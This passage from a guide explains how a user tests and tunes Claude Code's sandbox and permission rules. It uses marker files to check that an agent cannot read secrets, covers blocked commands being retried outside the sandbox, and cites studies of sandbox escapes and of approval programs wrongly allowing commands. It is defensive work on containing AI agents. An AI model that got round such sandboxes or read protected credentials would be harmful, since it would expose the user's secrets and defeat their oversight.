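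| `dontAsk` | Claude Code refuses it |

Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` turns the retry off. If Dana wants to keep it, an ask rule for `Bash(dangerouslyDisableSandbox:true)` forces a prompt in each of these modes where the retry could otherwise run, and it takes precedence over allow rules. Dana can also avoid writing many allow rules by choosing the sandbox's auto-allow mode. Most sandboxed commands then run without a prompt, but running a command outside the sandbox still requires approval.

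A repository can also weaken the sandbox, because its settings may list commands to run outside it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code ignores these entries if Dana turns off the retry with the `--settings` option at startup, but not if Dana does so in the user settings file. For an unfamiliar repository, Dana should therefore use the command-line option, along with `failIfUnavailable`.

### Testing with marker files

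Dana shouldn't test the policy on real secrets, since a failed test would send one to the model. A marker file, which contains a unique but worthless string such as `MARKER-AWS-7193`, is a safe substitute.

| Target | Marker | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| `.env` | `~/shop/.env.marker` | Refused |
| `docs/key` | `~/.ssh/marker`, with a link to it at `~/shop/docs/marker-link` | Refused under both names |
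| The old backup | `~/shop-backup/marker.txt` | Refused |
| Cloud credentials | `~/.aws/marker` | Refused |
| The notes | `~/notes/marker.txt` | Refused |
| The test data | `~/shop/tests/marker.json` | The agent reads it |
| The metadata service | No file, only a request to its address | No answer from the service |

These markers test rules for patterns and directories. To test a rule for a single file, such as `~/.npmrc`, Dana can move the real file out of the agent's reach and put a marker in its place.

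Dana first reads every marker in an ordinary terminal, because a misspelled path would otherwise look like a successful refusal. The agent should also be able to read the marker in `tests`. If it can't, its reads may be failing for some unrelated reason, and the other refusals prove little.

Dana then starts a new session and asks the agent to read each marker by several routes, without telling it the strings.

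| Route | What to ask for | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| File tool | Open the file with Read | The permission rules |
| Shell command | Run `cat` on the file | The rules for recognised commands, then the sandbox |
| Script | Run a short script that contains the path and prints the file | The sandbox |
| Search | Search the directory above the marker for the word `MARKER` | Whether the file is readable when the command doesn't name it |
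| Link | Repeat the first three with `docs/marker-link` | Path resolution |

The script matters most, because a permission rule may refuse `cat` before the command reaches the sandbox. Anthropic warns that commands typed at Claude Code's `!` prompt usually run outside the sandbox, so Dana has to ask the agent to run each one and decline any offer to retry. Apache Magpie recommends running one command at a time, so that it is clear which command was refused.

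According to Apache Magpie, a blocked file typically gives "No such file or directory" on Linux and "Operation not permitted" on macOS, so the test should check for the marker strings rather than a particular error message. Dana can search the output and the session transcript for these strings, and the test fails if any string from a protected file appears. Commey used the same method, checking responses and server logs for unique strings instead of trusting the broker's report that it had refused.

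An error from the metadata service also counts as a failed test, because it shows that the command reached the service. AWS's service returns status 401 to a request without a session token, whereas Claude Code's proxy returns 403 when it refuses a request. Dana should repeat the request with the proxy settings removed, since a hostile script could ignore them.

Dana should test write access to control files by trying to create, change, rename and delete a harmless file, each as a separate test. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) found that a sandbox that refuses a write can still allow a deletion. The researchers' model of the sandbox had assumed otherwise, and they discovered the error by running commands in the real one. Of the 66 commands that the sandbox could judge, 5 took effect, and 1 was a genuine escape.

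### Testing each layer and the failure to start

Testing the complete policy can hide a broken layer, because the other layer still blocks the read. Dana should repeat the reads with only the permission rules active, then with only the sandbox. For the second run, Dana has to put the deny entries directly into the sandbox's `denyRead` list, because removing the `Read` rules also removes their copies from the sandbox. If a marker leaks in both runs, the two layers share a gap. Commey wrote down the expected result of each of 52 cases, then ran them all against both the broker and its sandbox. Three cases gave different results in the two, as intended.

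Dana also has to check what happens when there is no sandbox. On a spare Linux machine with the same settings, Dana can uninstall bubblewrap and start Claude Code, which should exit if `failIfUnavailable` is on. If the sandbox fails later in a session, Claude Code should refuse the commands it would have sandboxed, with a message that begins "Sandbox is required". Commands that Dana has excluded from the sandbox will still run.

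Finally, Dana can ask the agent to run a command that the sandbox is certain to block and see whether the agent retries it outside the sandbox. With the retry turned off, the agent should not show a prompt or run the command again.

Dana should repeat all these tests after changing the settings, adding an MCP server, or updating the agent or the operating system. Updates can change defaults and checks. Before Claude Code version 2.1.285, for example, a project's settings could turn the retry back on after the user had turned it off. Before version 2.1.310, Claude Code didn't check at startup for the Ubuntu restriction that prevents bubblewrap from running.

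A layer that uses a language model can change without an update on Dana's machine. In Yang's study, the provider answered 50 of 112 batches for one judge with an unexpected model version. In 36 of those batches, the only sign was the response field identifying the model. If Dana relies on auto mode's classifier, a monthly test is sensible even when nothing seems to have changed.

### Finding and narrowing an over-blocking rule

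A policy that blocks too much usually causes errors that look like faults in the project. Anthropic's documentation lists several:

- Git reports `unable to unlink old` when it has to replace a file that the sandbox protects from writing.
- Git can't create `index.lock` if Dana started the agent in a subdirectory and `.git` is outside the writable area.
- A database client reports that the network is unreachable, although the host is on the allowed list.

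If the same command works in an ordinary terminal, the sandbox is the likely cause.

Li measured this drawback for command approval under the read-only policy. The table shows how many harmless read-only commands each program did not automatically approve, and how many commands outside that policy it wrongly approved.

| Approval program | Harmless commands not approved (of 161) | Other commands approved (of 316) |
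|---|---|---|
| Qwen Code | 3 | 53 |
| OpenCode | 4 | 48 |
| Roo Code | 4 | 12 |
| Gemini CLI | 6 | 39 |
| ShellPlan | 12 | 0 |
| Continue | 18 | 18 |
| Mistral Vibe | 28 | 2 |
| Codex CLI | 37 | 2 |

Most of the stricter programs interrupted harmless work more often, but a few missing entries can cause most of the interruptions. When Li replayed real agent sessions, ShellPlan refused 221 read-only steps, and two commands accounted for 198 of them: `cd` and `nl`, which numbers the lines of a file. Dana should therefore log refusals and fix the most frequent one first.

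Even rare refusals can stop a long job. Commey's broker completed 43 of 46 single operations but only 4 of 7 workflows, which combine several operations. Dana should test whole jobs, such as fixing a bug and committing the result, as well as individual commands.

An exception should give a job only the access it lacks. If a build needs to write to a cache, Dana can add the cache directory to `allowWrite`, and if it needs to reach a package server, Dana can add the server's host to `allowedDomains`. Both changes keep the command in the sandbox. Excluding the command from the sandbox gives it Dana's full access to files and the network, so that should be the last resort.

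The shop's tests need a database, and on Linux a sandboxed command can't connect directly to a database server running outside its sandbox. Dana could exclude `npm test` from the sandbox, but then every package the tests load could read `~/.aws/credentials`. It's better for the test script to start a throwaway database and shut it down afterwards, because a sandboxed command can connect to a server it started itself.

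If a tool such as Docker can't run in the sandbox, Dana should exclude the exact command from it and add an ask rule so that each run needs approval. `docker compose build` is much narrower than `docker *`, but the agent can still edit the project's Docker files before the command runs, so Dana has to review those files before approving. After adding any exception, Dana should rerun all the marker tests, even those that seem unrelated.
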